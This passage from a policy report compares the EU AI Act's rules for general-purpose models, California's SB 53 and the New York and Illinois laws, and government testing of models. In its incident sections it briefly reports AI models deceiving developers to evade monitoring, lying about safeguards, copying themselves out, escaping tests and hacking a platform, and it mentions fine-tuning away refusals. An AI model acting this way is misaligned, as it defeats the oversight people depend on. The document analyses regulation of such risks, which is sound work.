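The developer notifies the Commission before training starts, and the framework is due in April, while training is still under way. The requirement to confirm the framework two weeks before release, by 17 June, therefore makes no difference in this case. It would matter to a developer that learned only on 1 June that extra post-training would push its model over the threshold. That developer could notify as late as 15 June, which would make its framework due four weeks later, on 13 July. But to release on 1 July, it would still have to confirm the framework by 17 June.

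Outside evaluation takes longer to arrange than these deadlines suggest. A public call open for 20 business days, followed by 20 business days of testing, would have to begin in early May, and the results would still arrive just before release, too late to retrain the model. A developer that intended to act on the findings would need to start the call earlier or delay the release.

The extension allows the developer to send the full report up to 15 business days late, which means by 22 July if no public holidays intervene. To qualify, the developer must send an interim report without delay, and the AI Office must consider that the developer is acting in good faith. The interim report contains the reasons for proceeding, the conditions that would void those reasons, and any wider changes in risk. It need not contain the test results, sample outputs or evaluators' reports, so for three weeks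 the AI Office might have the developer's conclusion without most of the evidence.

This delay is probably tolerable for a hosted model, because the developer can still withdraw the model. But the Code gives open-weight models the same extension. If people downloaded an open-weight model as quickly as they download gpt-oss-120b, they would make about 2 million copies before the full report arrived.

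With or without the extension, the developer in this example can release the model without waiting for an answer, because neither the Act nor the Code requires the AI Office to accept the notification, the framework or the model report first. Even the FDA's 30-day wait before human trials gives the regulator more control. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication, the Commission has been able to demand access to a model, order changes and impose fines since 2 August 2026. But it has to choose to use these powers.

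The AI Office could still raise concerns informally between March and July, and a developer would have good reason to listen because the Office can fine it later. But the Office would not have the final test results unless the company shared them early. A deadline for the model report two or three weeks before release would give officials time to read it without creating an approval requirement. Martino Lena notes that Hungary has suggested going further and placing EU safety teams inside frontier companies.

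### Who signed the Code

The European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the others are smaller European companies. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta said in July 2025 that it would not sign. No Chinese developer is on the list, although Chinese companies now make the best open-weight models.

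A company that has not signed the Code must still comply with the Act, and under Article 55 it has to show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". It could use other tests or a different report, but there is no agreed list of alternatives. The Code's deadlines and the five random samples do not bind it. If it released an open-weight model, the AI Office might have little time to judge an unfamiliar method before people began downloading the weights. Even for a company that has signed, following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

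There is little public evidence about the quality of the first model reports, which the AI Office receives in confidence. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that OpenAI has outlined how its safety, security and transparency work matches the Code. A company's description of its own practices cannot show whether its tests were good or whether officials found its report convincing.

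The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, says in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. Mätzler interprets the requests as a sign that the AI Office now expects companies to have their documents ready. The office's AI safety unit has only about 40 people, according to a New York Times investigation summarised in Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026). They will have to read reports on tens of models if the threshold for systemic risk stays where it is.

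## The EU AI Act after release

Once a model is on the EU market, other companies start building products with it. The AI Act calls them "downstream providers", though many people call them integrators. They have a right to information about the model, and some take on heavy duties for what they build. The developer of a model with systemic risk must keep monitoring it, report serious incidents and update its model report.

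### What integrators receive

The information that developers owe integrators must also be enough for them to comply with the Act themselves, according to the European Commission's *Article 53*, an official online copy of the provision. Developers can still protect trade secrets. They must provide the documents without waiting for a request, according to the European Commission. An annex to the Act, which Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 12* reproduces, sets the minimum contents:

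- the tasks the model is meant for, the kinds of system it can go into, and the uses the developer forbids
- its release date, licence and means of distribution
- its architecture and number of parameters
- the type, format and maximum size of its inputs and outputs
- the instructions, tools and infrastructure an integrator needs
- the type and origin of the training data, and how the developer selected it

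This list does not include test results. The AI Office can ask for them, but a software firm might receive everything on the list and still not know how often the model misreads a CV. The general duty to explain the model's limitations should partly fill this gap. Companies that follow the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* also agree to answer integrators' requests for further necessary information, normally within 14 days.

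An integrator that doesn't get what it needs can complain to the European Commission, using a form described in *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (European Commission, 2026). The integrator must identify itself and give reasons. The Commission promises confidentiality, but a small firm may still hesitate to report the company its whole product depends on.

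### One model in a hiring tool

Suppose a software firm takes the 200-billion-parameter model from the earlier example, released in July 2027, and builds a tool that ranks job applications. A supermarket chain uses the tool to decide whom to interview. Hiring is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the tool needs much more than the model's paperwork. Wilson Sonsini notes that a postponement in 2026 moved the start date of the main rules for listed uses to 2 December 2027. If the firm launches the tool in early 2028, the duties divide as follows.

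| Company | Role under the Act | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Provider of the model | Documents the model, agrees in writing how it will help the software firm, and manages systemic risks |
| Software firm | Provider of a high-risk system | Manages the tool's risks, checks its data, records logs, makes human oversight possible, writes instructions, assesses compliance and registers the tool in an EU database |
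| Supermarket chain | "Deployer", the Act's term for an organisation that uses a system | Follows the instructions, puts competent staff in charge, checks the data it enters, keeps logs for at least six months and tells applicants about the tool |

The software firm has most of the duties. It knows what the tool is for, so it can run a test that the developer could not, submitting the same CV under a man's name and a woman's name and comparing the rankings. If the results differ, the firm can change its instructions to the model or the data it uses, but it may need the developer's help to find the cause. For hiring tools, the firm assesses its own compliance, and no outside body has to approve the product. An applicant whom the chain rejects can ask it to explain the tool's role in the decision.

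The European Commission's *Article 25* requires this written agreement, which must specify the information, technical access and other assistance that the software firm needs to comply. The AI Office may publish voluntary contract terms, which would help small firms negotiate these agreements.

Under the same article, a user can become a provider. The supermarket chain would become one if it put its own name on the tool or substantially modified it. It could also become one if it set up a general chatbot to rank applications without the software firm, because it would be changing the chatbot's purpose to a high-risk one. The chatbot's original provider would then have to share its documentation and known failure modes and give technical access for testing. But the original provider has no such duty if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn the chatbot into a high-risk system.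 Many companies will probably add this restriction to their terms, since it is easy to do. The supermarket chain would then have all the duties of a provider without a right to this help.

*Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from the regulation think tank CERRE, describes real supply chains as often far more complex and dynamic than the Act's fixed roles. For example, a cloud company might host the model while a consultant fine-tunes it and a third firm supplies the CV data.

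Most AI products have no such chain of duties. When the European Commission drafted the Act, it estimated that 85 per cent of AI systems would face no requirements. A tool that only drafts discharge letters is probably among them, unless it counts as a medical device. The hospital's software firm would therefore receive the developer's documents but might have no duty to test whether the letters omit allergies.

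### When a modifier becomes a developer

The software firm might also fine-tune the model on old job applications, which would make it a downstream modifier. The Act does not say how large a change makes a modifier the legal provider of a new model. In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission answers that the change must be significant for the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication, it looks for a modification that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For the model in the example, the threshold is:

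(1.2 × 10^25) ÷ 3 = 4 × 10^24 FLOP

If the firm has a million applications of 1,000 tokens each and trains on them three times, it uses:

6 × (200 × 10^9) × (3 × 10^9) = 3.6 × 10^21 FLOP

This is about 0.03 per cent of the original compute. To cross the threshold, the firm would have to train the model on about 3.3 trillion tokens, which would take 10,000 H100 chips about nine days at half speed, and few hiring companies will do that much training.

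A modifier that crosses the threshold only has to document its own changes and new data. But if the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too. The modifier must then notify the Commission, test the model, reduce its risks and report incidents. The guidelines' reason is that the original developer could not reasonably foresee the effects of such a large modification.

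If a modifier does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other model. For the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, the threshold is 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP if the modifier knows the original compute, but only 3.3 × 10^22 if it does not. A modifier could therefore take on a developer's duties because the original developer kept its compute secret.

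DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) raises the problem of unknown compute and criticises "significant change" as vague. Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* describes the threshold as quite high. The Commission agrees that few modifications may meet it now, but expects more to as companies use more compute for them.

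A more serious objection is that compute is a poor measure of how dangerous a modification is. Fine-tuning an open-weight model to stop refusing harmful requests can take a tiny fraction of the compute used to train it. Connecting a model to new tools may require no training. Several companies could also modify a model in turn, each staying below the one-third threshold, and together change it a great deal.

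The one-third figure is only an indication, so the Commission could argue that a small modification had significantly changed a model's systemic risk. That would be harder to argue because the Commission wrote in its own summary of the guidelines that modifiers become providers "specifically when" they exceed one-third. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. A much lower threshold would burden thousands of firms with paperwork for harmless changes. It would be better to keep the one-third test for ordinary documentation and add a separate trigger for removing safeguards from a model with systemic risk.

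Two details could affect the software firm even if it does no large training run. If the firm fine-tunes the model through the developer's online service, the developer may count as the modifier because it still controls the weights. And if the developer has clearly excluded the EU from its market, a firm that still brings the model into the EU inside a product becomes the model's provider.

### The open-source exemption

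Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from both documentation duties and, if they are based outside the EU, don't need a representative there. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, because publishing the weights reveals little about the data.

The Commission interprets the exemption narrowly. Anyone must be free to obtain, use, change and redistribute the model, and the developer must publish the weights, the architecture and information on its use. A licence does not qualify if it limits use to research or requires companies to get separate permission once they pass a certain number of monthly users. The developer cannot charge for access or offer the model only on its own ad-supported website, but it can sell optional support. It can also forbid particular dangerous uses, if the restriction is proportionate and does not single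 out certain groups.

An integrator still has the published information, which must cover at least the model's inputs and outputs, its capabilities and limitations, and the technical means of integrating it. The integrator can also study the weights, although a small software firm may lack the skill to learn much from them.

Developers of open models are exempt from preparing some documents, but not if the model has systemic risk, and they must then also assess that risk. They may have to assess and reduce it before they publish the weights, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, because safety measures are harder to apply afterwards. Under the current threshold, the 70-billion-parameter model could qualify for the exemption, but the 200-billion-parameter one could not. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, it would extend the exemption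 to many larger open models.

Article 25 creates an awkward duty for open-source model developers of any size. It exempts free and open-source tools from the written agreement required with the maker of a high-risk system, but the exemption doesn't cover general-purpose models. A software firm that builds a hiring tool on a downloaded model therefore apparently still needs an agreement with the model's developer, who may never have heard of the firm.

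### Monitoring and new model reports

Under the code of practice, developers of models with systemic risk agree to keep looking for evidence that their original assessment was wrong. They can collect feedback from users, pay people who find faults, and search online forums and known malware for signs of misuse. They also agree to give independent researchers free access to their most capable released models, including versions with fewer safeguards, unless a model is similarly safe to an earlier one. Developers learn most from these measures about hosted models, whose use they can monitor directly.

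A company that has signed the code must update its model report when it has reason to think that its justification for releasing the model no longer holds. This could be because:

- a condition that the first report said would void the justification has occurred
- the model has gained abilities or tools, or can compute for longer on each question
- people are using it in materially different ways, or integrators are building it into new kinds of product
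- a serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one
- new research suggests that the original tests missed something

If the developer plans a change that would trigger an update, such as letting the model operate a web browser, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. This is stricter than the rule for the first report, which can arrive up to 15 business days after release.

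A company must also update the report at least every six months for its most capable models. For the model released on 1 July 2027, the update is due by about 1 January 2028. The company can skip it if the model has not changed, if it will release a more capable one within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The first exception is questionable because an unchanged model can become more dangerous when integrators connect it to new systems. The AI Office would have to rely on the company to notice and report that.

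### Incident reports

The Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The code sets deadlines for these reports, counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved. Makers of high-risk systems, such as the hiring tool, will have similar deadlines under Article 73 of the Act.

| Harm | Developer of a model with systemic risk | Maker of a high-risk system |
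|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights or a model copying itself out | 5 days | No separate deadline |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days | 15 days |

A developer that has signed the code updates its report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it. All these periods are long compared with the few hours a US reactor operator has. Two weeks is reasonable for investigating a biased hiring tool, but five days is a long time if a model has copied itself to someone else's computers.

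The duty to report incidents covers more than the risk assessment before release. According to the Commission's guidelines, it covers any malfunction of the model that directly or indirectly leads to one of the listed harms, even if the harm is not systemic. If the missing allergy in a discharge letter led to a patient's death, the developer would have to report it within ten days of learning that its model was involved.

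However, the model's developer may never learn of a fault found in a downstream tool. Suppose the supermarket chain discovers in 2028 that its hiring tool ranks women lower after parental leave. The chain must tell the software firm, which must report the breach of discrimination law to a national authority within 15 days, or within two if it is a "widespread infringement" affecting people in several countries. The Act does not clearly require either company to tell the developer, so other hiring tools built on the same model might keep the fault. Under REACH, by contrast, a user of a chemical must tell the supplier about a newly discovered hazard. The software firm's written agreement with the developer could include a similar duty. The Act does not require such an agreement for the hospital's letter tool, which is probably not high-risk.

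### Powers since August 2026

Only the AI Office can enforce the rules for general-purpose models (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to use the Commission's formal powers. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes these powers as a sequence. The Office can begin by demanding documents, including model reports. If these are insufficient, or if the Commission's panel of independent scientists warns of a systemic risk, the Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, through the developer's online service or by other technical means. It can then require the developer to comply or to reduce a risk, and in the most serious cases to restrict,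 withdraw or recall the model.

The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage is higher once turnover exceeds €500 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph estimates a maximum of more than €9 billion. Refusing an information request is itself punishable, as The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* points out, so a developer cannot avoid a fine by hiding evidence of a worse violation.

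If the national authority investigating the hiring tool cannot get the information it needs about the underlying model, it can ask the AI Office to use these powers to obtain it. The Office must supply the information it considers relevant within 30 days.

### Products built by the model's own developer

Developers also sell finished products, and a 2026 amendment changed who supervises them. The amending regulation, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), took effect on 27 July. Previously, the AI Office could supervise a product when the same company had developed both the product and the model. The European Commission's *Article 75* now makes the Office exclusively responsible for such products, including those where the model and product come from different companies in the same group. The article also covers AI systems in very large online platforms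 and search engines.

National authorities remain responsible for AI in several sensitive areas, such as critical infrastructure, the courts, and products that already have EU safety rules, like machinery. They are also still responsible for certain systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions.

Hiring is not among these exceptions. If the model's developer sold a hiring tool, the AI Office would supervise the tool and receive its incident reports, while a national authority would supervise an identical tool from the independent software firm. This helps because a single regulator can examine both the model and its use without having to piece together what two companies know. But a national authority that suspects a problem with the developer's tool has to ask the AI Office to act, and may wait up to four months to hear whether it will.

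### Dialogue first, with a small staff

The AI Office plans to start with talks rather than fines. In an online answer about its new powers, the European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues with developers a "first tool of choice" and says it may use formal powers if the dialogues are not enough. The guidelines also encourage informal cooperation while a model is still in training. Companies may speak more openly if they do not expect an immediate penalty.

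If a developer offers during the dialogue to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter, much as it does in competition cases. Christoph warns that if the talks produce only vague assurances, developers will conclude that the Office wants to avoid confrontation. He compares the Office's position with the Commission's early enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months and imposed no fines in the first year, but the platforms began to take the law more seriously.

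The AI Office's safety unit has only about 40 people. The team enforcing the platform law was larger and had years of experience from competition cases. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends having at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The 2026 amendment adds to the Office's workload by requiring it to supervise developers' own products as well.

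National authorities may not be able to take on much of the work. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) cites delays in setting up national supervision as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. The Commission is also reportedly planning formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI. These would probably need some of the specialists who read model reports.

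## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

The EU's AI Office receives most developers' reports in confidence. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, relies more on publication. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a press release from Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, says that California asks for less detail than the EU but lets anyone read the documents. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws.

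### Which models and companies California covers

SB 53 applies to "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The 200-billion-parameter model in the EU examples used about an eighth of that, so SB 53 would not cover it, although the EU would presume that it has systemic risk.

A company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts training a model that it intends to take past the threshold. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), puts most duties on "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Money from investors does not count as revenue, so a new company could raise several billion dollars, train a frontier model and still have only the lighter duties until the year after its revenue passed $500 million.

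A firm that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model apparently isn't a frontier developer unless it uses more than 10^26 operations itself. The EU's guideline sets the threshold for modifiers at a third of the original model's compute, and few firms reach even that.

The law also covers a narrow set of dangers. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

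- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evade the control of its developer or user

A model that left drug allergies out of discharge letters in hundreds of hospitals might kill more than 50 people, but these errors would not meet SB 53's definition and could be covered only by other laws.

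### From training to release

| When | What the developer does | Which developers | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design stage | Writes, publishes and follows a safety framework, and reviews it at least once a year | Large | The public |
| During internal use | Sends summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months | Large | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
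| By the day of release | Publishes a report on each new or substantially modified frontier model | All, with more detail from large ones | The public |
| Within 15 days of discovery | Reports a critical safety incident | All | The Office of Emergency Services |
| Within 24 hours of discovery | Discloses an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | All | A suitable authority, such as the police |

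The safety framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, but the law sets no minimum standard for any of them. The subjects include how the company decides that a model could cause a catastrophe, what safeguards it then adds, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased weights. The company must also describe how it reviews its assessments before it releases a model or uses one extensively inside the company.

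Developers do not have to tell California when they begin a training run, so the summaries on internal use may be the state's first information about an unreleased model. A company can submit these summaries on a different schedule if the schedule is reasonable and the company informs the Office of Emergency Services in writing. The summaries must cover "any assessment" of risk from internal use, but the law doesn't specify how often a company must make one. President Biden's 2023 order had a similar weakness. California's law partly makes up for this by requiring a company's framework to explain how it assesses and manages risks from internal use, and by requiring the company to follow that framework.

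Every frontier developer's release report includes basic facts such as the release date, the languages the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large developer also summarizes its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and how much outside evaluators took part. It can include all this in the "system card" that many companies already publish with a new model. It may remove trade secrets and details whose disclosure would endanger security, but must justify what it removes and keep the full text for five years.

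The software firm that makes the hospital's letter-writing tool can read this report without asking the developer for it. The firm would learn which uses the developer intended for the model, but probably not how often the model omits an allergy.

SB 53 doesn't let the state delay a release while officials read the documents. Sharing a model with outsiders mainly so they can develop or evaluate it doesn't count as release, so a company can have outsiders test it before publishing anything.

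### Incidents, employees and fines

Four kinds of event are critical safety incidents:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has become reality
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury
- a frontier model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour

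Only the last of these can be reportable before anyone is harmed. Wiener's press release describes it as the first such requirement in the world and gives the example of a developer that, during routine testing, catches a model lying about how well its safeguards against bioweapons are working.

The developer of a frontier model does not have to report a theft of its weights to California until someone has been hurt. By then, the thieves might already have passed on many copies. Under the EU's code of practice, a developer reports a theft of weights within five days.

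SB 53 also protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents when they report concerns to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give the reporting employee monthly updates on the investigation, and share the disclosures with directors and officers every quarter.

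Under SB 53, an employee who sues over retaliation must first show that speaking up probably contributed to it. The company must then prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have taken the same action anyway. The law does not require employees to speak up, but it makes doing so less risky. These rules might have helped at Boeing, where employees did not tell the FAA about a worrying test result.

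Only the attorney general can seek fines, of up to $1 million per violation. A large developer can be liable for failing to publish a document or report an incident, making a materially false statement about its risks, or not following its own framework. The section on fines does not mention smaller frontier developers, although they must also publish release reports and report incidents.

A $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company that makes $500 million a year. The EU could fine the same company at least 15 times as much. The attorney general could seek several fines at once, but a company with tens of billions in revenue would probably worry more about the publicity.

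The law creates no new liability for harm that a model causes. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that technology industry lobbying had weakened the bill and that safety and liability provisions had been traded away.

### What New York and Illinois change

All three states had enacted their laws by October 2026, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. California's law has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which the state amended after Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 was still awaiting the governor's signature in mid-2026, when the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared the three laws.

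New York and Illinois use California's threshold of 10^26 operations and nearly the same definitions of a large developer and a catastrophic risk. Like California, they require release reports and a framework. The table shows the main differences.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | $3 million for a repeat violation |
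| Independent audit of large developers | No | No | Yes |
| Large developers file ownership and business details | No | Yes | Yes |

The three-day deadline in New York and Illinois may in effect become the deadline for the whole country. A frontier developer will usually offer its models in all three states, and once it has reported an incident to New York or Illinois, it gains little by waiting another 12 days to tell California.

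New York is setting up an office for frontier developers in its Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. The RAISE Act also allows the state to make detailed rules, so officials could clarify a vague requirement without waiting for the legislature.

Illinois makes the larger change by requiring outside auditors. California's law requires a company to describe how it uses third parties, but not to hire an auditor. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that Illinois has no licensing system for these auditors, so the value of an audit will depend heavily on which auditor a company chooses and what it asks the auditor to examine. An auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own framework would have to pass a company that followed a weak one.

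All three laws could lose much of their force if Congress overrides state rules on model development, as one draft federal bill proposed.

### When the company writes the standard

In each state, the developer decides what level of risk is acceptable and which tests to run. It must then publish its framework, and the state can fine the developer if it doesn't follow the framework or misdescribes what it has done. Before SB 53, leading developers had made many of these commitments voluntarily and could drop them without legal consequences.

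AEI calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can track. A statute that named a particular test for hacking skill, for example, might be out of date before the legislature met again. *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Ziosi et al., 2026), adds that lawmakers who act before they have enough evidence may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting for it may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce that evidence by having companies explain their practices and letting the government check their claims.

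A company can write a poor framework and still comply with it. Suppose one developer promises not to release any model that completes more than 40 per cent of a set of hacking tasks, while another promises only to "take the results into account". The first can be fined for breaking its framework if it releases a model that scores 45 per cent, but the second could release one that scores 80 per cent without breaking its own. Companies therefore have a legal reason to make vague promises.

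A company can also change the commitments in its framework. It must publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days, but it can act on the new version before publishing it. The first developer could raise its limit to 50 per cent on 1 June, release the model on 2 June and publish the revised framework on 1 July. Its release report would summarise the risk assessment, but until 1 July anyone comparing the report with the published framework would be using the old limit.

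Publishing the frameworks does put some pressure on companies. Researchers, journalists and customers can compare them and ask why one developer accepts a risk that another refuses. A company that weakens its framework has to defend the decision in public. This works best when the frameworks are specific, but the fines give companies a reason to keep them vague.

California adopted the broad principles that Schuett and colleagues recommend, but little of the close supervision they recommend alongside those principles. SB 53 does not let the Office of Emergency Services inspect a company, test its models or reject its framework. The attorney general can investigate a suspected violation, but a poor decision is not a violation if the company's framework allows it.

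The argument about fast-changing technology is strongest for tests and numerical limits. It is weaker for basic duties that would probably still make sense several generations of models later, such as reporting stolen weights, testing a model before staff use it widely, or publishing a policy change before relying on it. A state could make these duties compulsory and let companies choose the tests.

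### The first year in California

There is little public evidence of how well SB 53 has worked. Incident reports, summaries on internal use and employees' reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must do the same for employees' reports. Both annual reports will combine the cases and remove names, so outsiders may still be unable to tell which company reported what.

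The definition of an incident has already caused uncertainty about what developers must report. AI companies disclosed dozens of loss-of-control incidents in 2026, including one in which OpenAI's agents hacked the platform Hugging Face. Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026), a CalMatters article published on 9 December, cites the office of state assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan as saying it is unclear whether the law required a report on any of them. If a model escapes from a test and copies another company's files, but nobody is hurt, the developer probably has to report it only if the model deceived the developer in a way that made a catastrophe more likely.

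The article does not mention any fines. The attorney general would have struggled to penalise a company for not reporting most of these incidents, because companies had no clear duty to report them.

Some supporters of SB 53 now want to replace much of it. Andrew Doris, policy director of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group that was one of the law's sponsors, now says it may have made Californians "somewhat safer, but certainly not safe". Ziosi still considers the law a critical first step, but says that California needs better ways to evaluate models and must make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

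Newsom has also changed course. In 2024 he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill by Wiener that included baseline safety standards and a way to shut models down. In September 2026 he ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations, as Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, reported. Two months later, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommended that the legislature:

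- have the state, instead of the companies, set baseline standards
- require independent testing during training, development and deployment
- widen incident reporting
- let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency
- let the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input

The first two recommendations would end California's reliance on standards that companies write for themselves. The state has already begun to prepare for outside checks with two bills that Newsom recently signed. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and standards for their independence. These laws could give California a safeguard that Illinois lacks, since Illinois requires audits but does not license the auditors.

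Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1 in the week of the CalMatters article. The bill would lower the harm threshold for a catastrophic risk from more than 50 deaths or serious injuries to one, require companies to disclose loss-of-control incidents, extend the law to more companies and allow a state agency to shut models down in an emergency. The legislature will not take it up until January 2027. If the bill keeps SB 53's three kinds of dangerous conduct, the law would still not cover an omission from a discharge letter, even a fatal one.

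### Frontier models below 10^26

California's compute threshold may need changing too. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that Anthropic had used less than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. Many used considerably less (quoted in backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*, LessWrong).

SB 53 counts the computation used for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. According to backslashN, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish has clarified that the company's figure also includes post-training and reinforcement learning. The two counts therefore appear to match in their main parts. They could still differ because SB 53 does not mention the computation used to generate synthetic training data, which the EU counts.

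A model can be very large and still fall below the threshold. One with 400 billion active parameters, trained on 30 trillion tokens, would use:

6 × (400 × 10^9) × (30 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP

This is more than seven times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The model would become a frontier model in California only if its developer used more than 2.8 × 10^25 additional FLOP for post-training.

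Anthropic is probably still a frontier developer, because a company needs only one model above the threshold to qualify. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on backslashN's post, guesses that Anthropic's most capable models, Fable and Mythos, used more than 10^26 operations, while some of its Opus models used less. But the framework, release reports, internal-use summaries and incident reports cover only models above the threshold. For models below it, SB 53 only encourages developers to report incidents. The protection for employees applies to any general-purpose model that a frontier developer makes, so an Anthropic employee could have legal protection for reporting a danger that the company had no duty to report.

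The law would not apply to a company that kept every model below 10^26 training operations. Staying below that threshold becomes easier as training methods improve, and the company's models could be as capable as those of a competitor that has to comply.

A lower threshold would cover these models again, but it would also cover older designs that are no longer near the frontier. Regulators could instead use pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before post-training. It improves with better algorithms as well as with more computation, and developers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be. But Kaplan points out that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, so a threshold based on loss would miss some of the abilities that matter most. Regulators would also have to make every company measure loss on the same text.

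A simpler option would be to keep the compute threshold and add a rule for companies that have already crossed it. They would have to treat any new model as a frontier model if it performed about as well on dangerous tasks as a model already covered. This rule would not cover companies whose models were all below the threshold, so California would still need to lower the threshold or let officials designate individual models, as the European Commission can.

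SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the law's definitions. The department must consider whether developers could tell before training that the law would apply to them, and whether outsiders could verify it. Unlike the European Commission, the department cannot change the threshold itself, so any new figure will need another vote in the legislature.

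## Testing by agreement with the US and UK governments

SB 53 gives California no power to test a model. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test frontier models, sometimes before release. Companies have agreed to give them access, though no law requires it. The Trump administration built on these agreements in 2026. In June it invited companies to show it their models early, and by October it was telling them that reporting incidents was "not optional".

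### How the institutes got access

The UK government announced its institute in November 2023 at a summit at Bletchley Park, where leading companies agreed to let governments test their models before and after release. The United States announced its own institute the same week and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. Both had "Safety" in their names until 2025.

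Politico reported in April 2024 that Google DeepMind was the only company to have given the UK institute anything close to early access to its models. That August, the US institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to their major new models before and after release. According to the Congressional Research Service, the agreements did not provide for public information about the tests or include every frontier developer. They also set no minimum number of days for access before release, so a company could hand over a model two months ahead or one week ahead.

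OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that it had given the UK institute versions of its models that do not refuse harmful requests, unpublished details of its safeguards, and the ability to switch off particular safeguards. With this access, testers can measure what a model is able to do without first spending weeks getting past its filters, and then test the filters separately. OpenAI also said that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a web browser for its user. An attacker could have used them to take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

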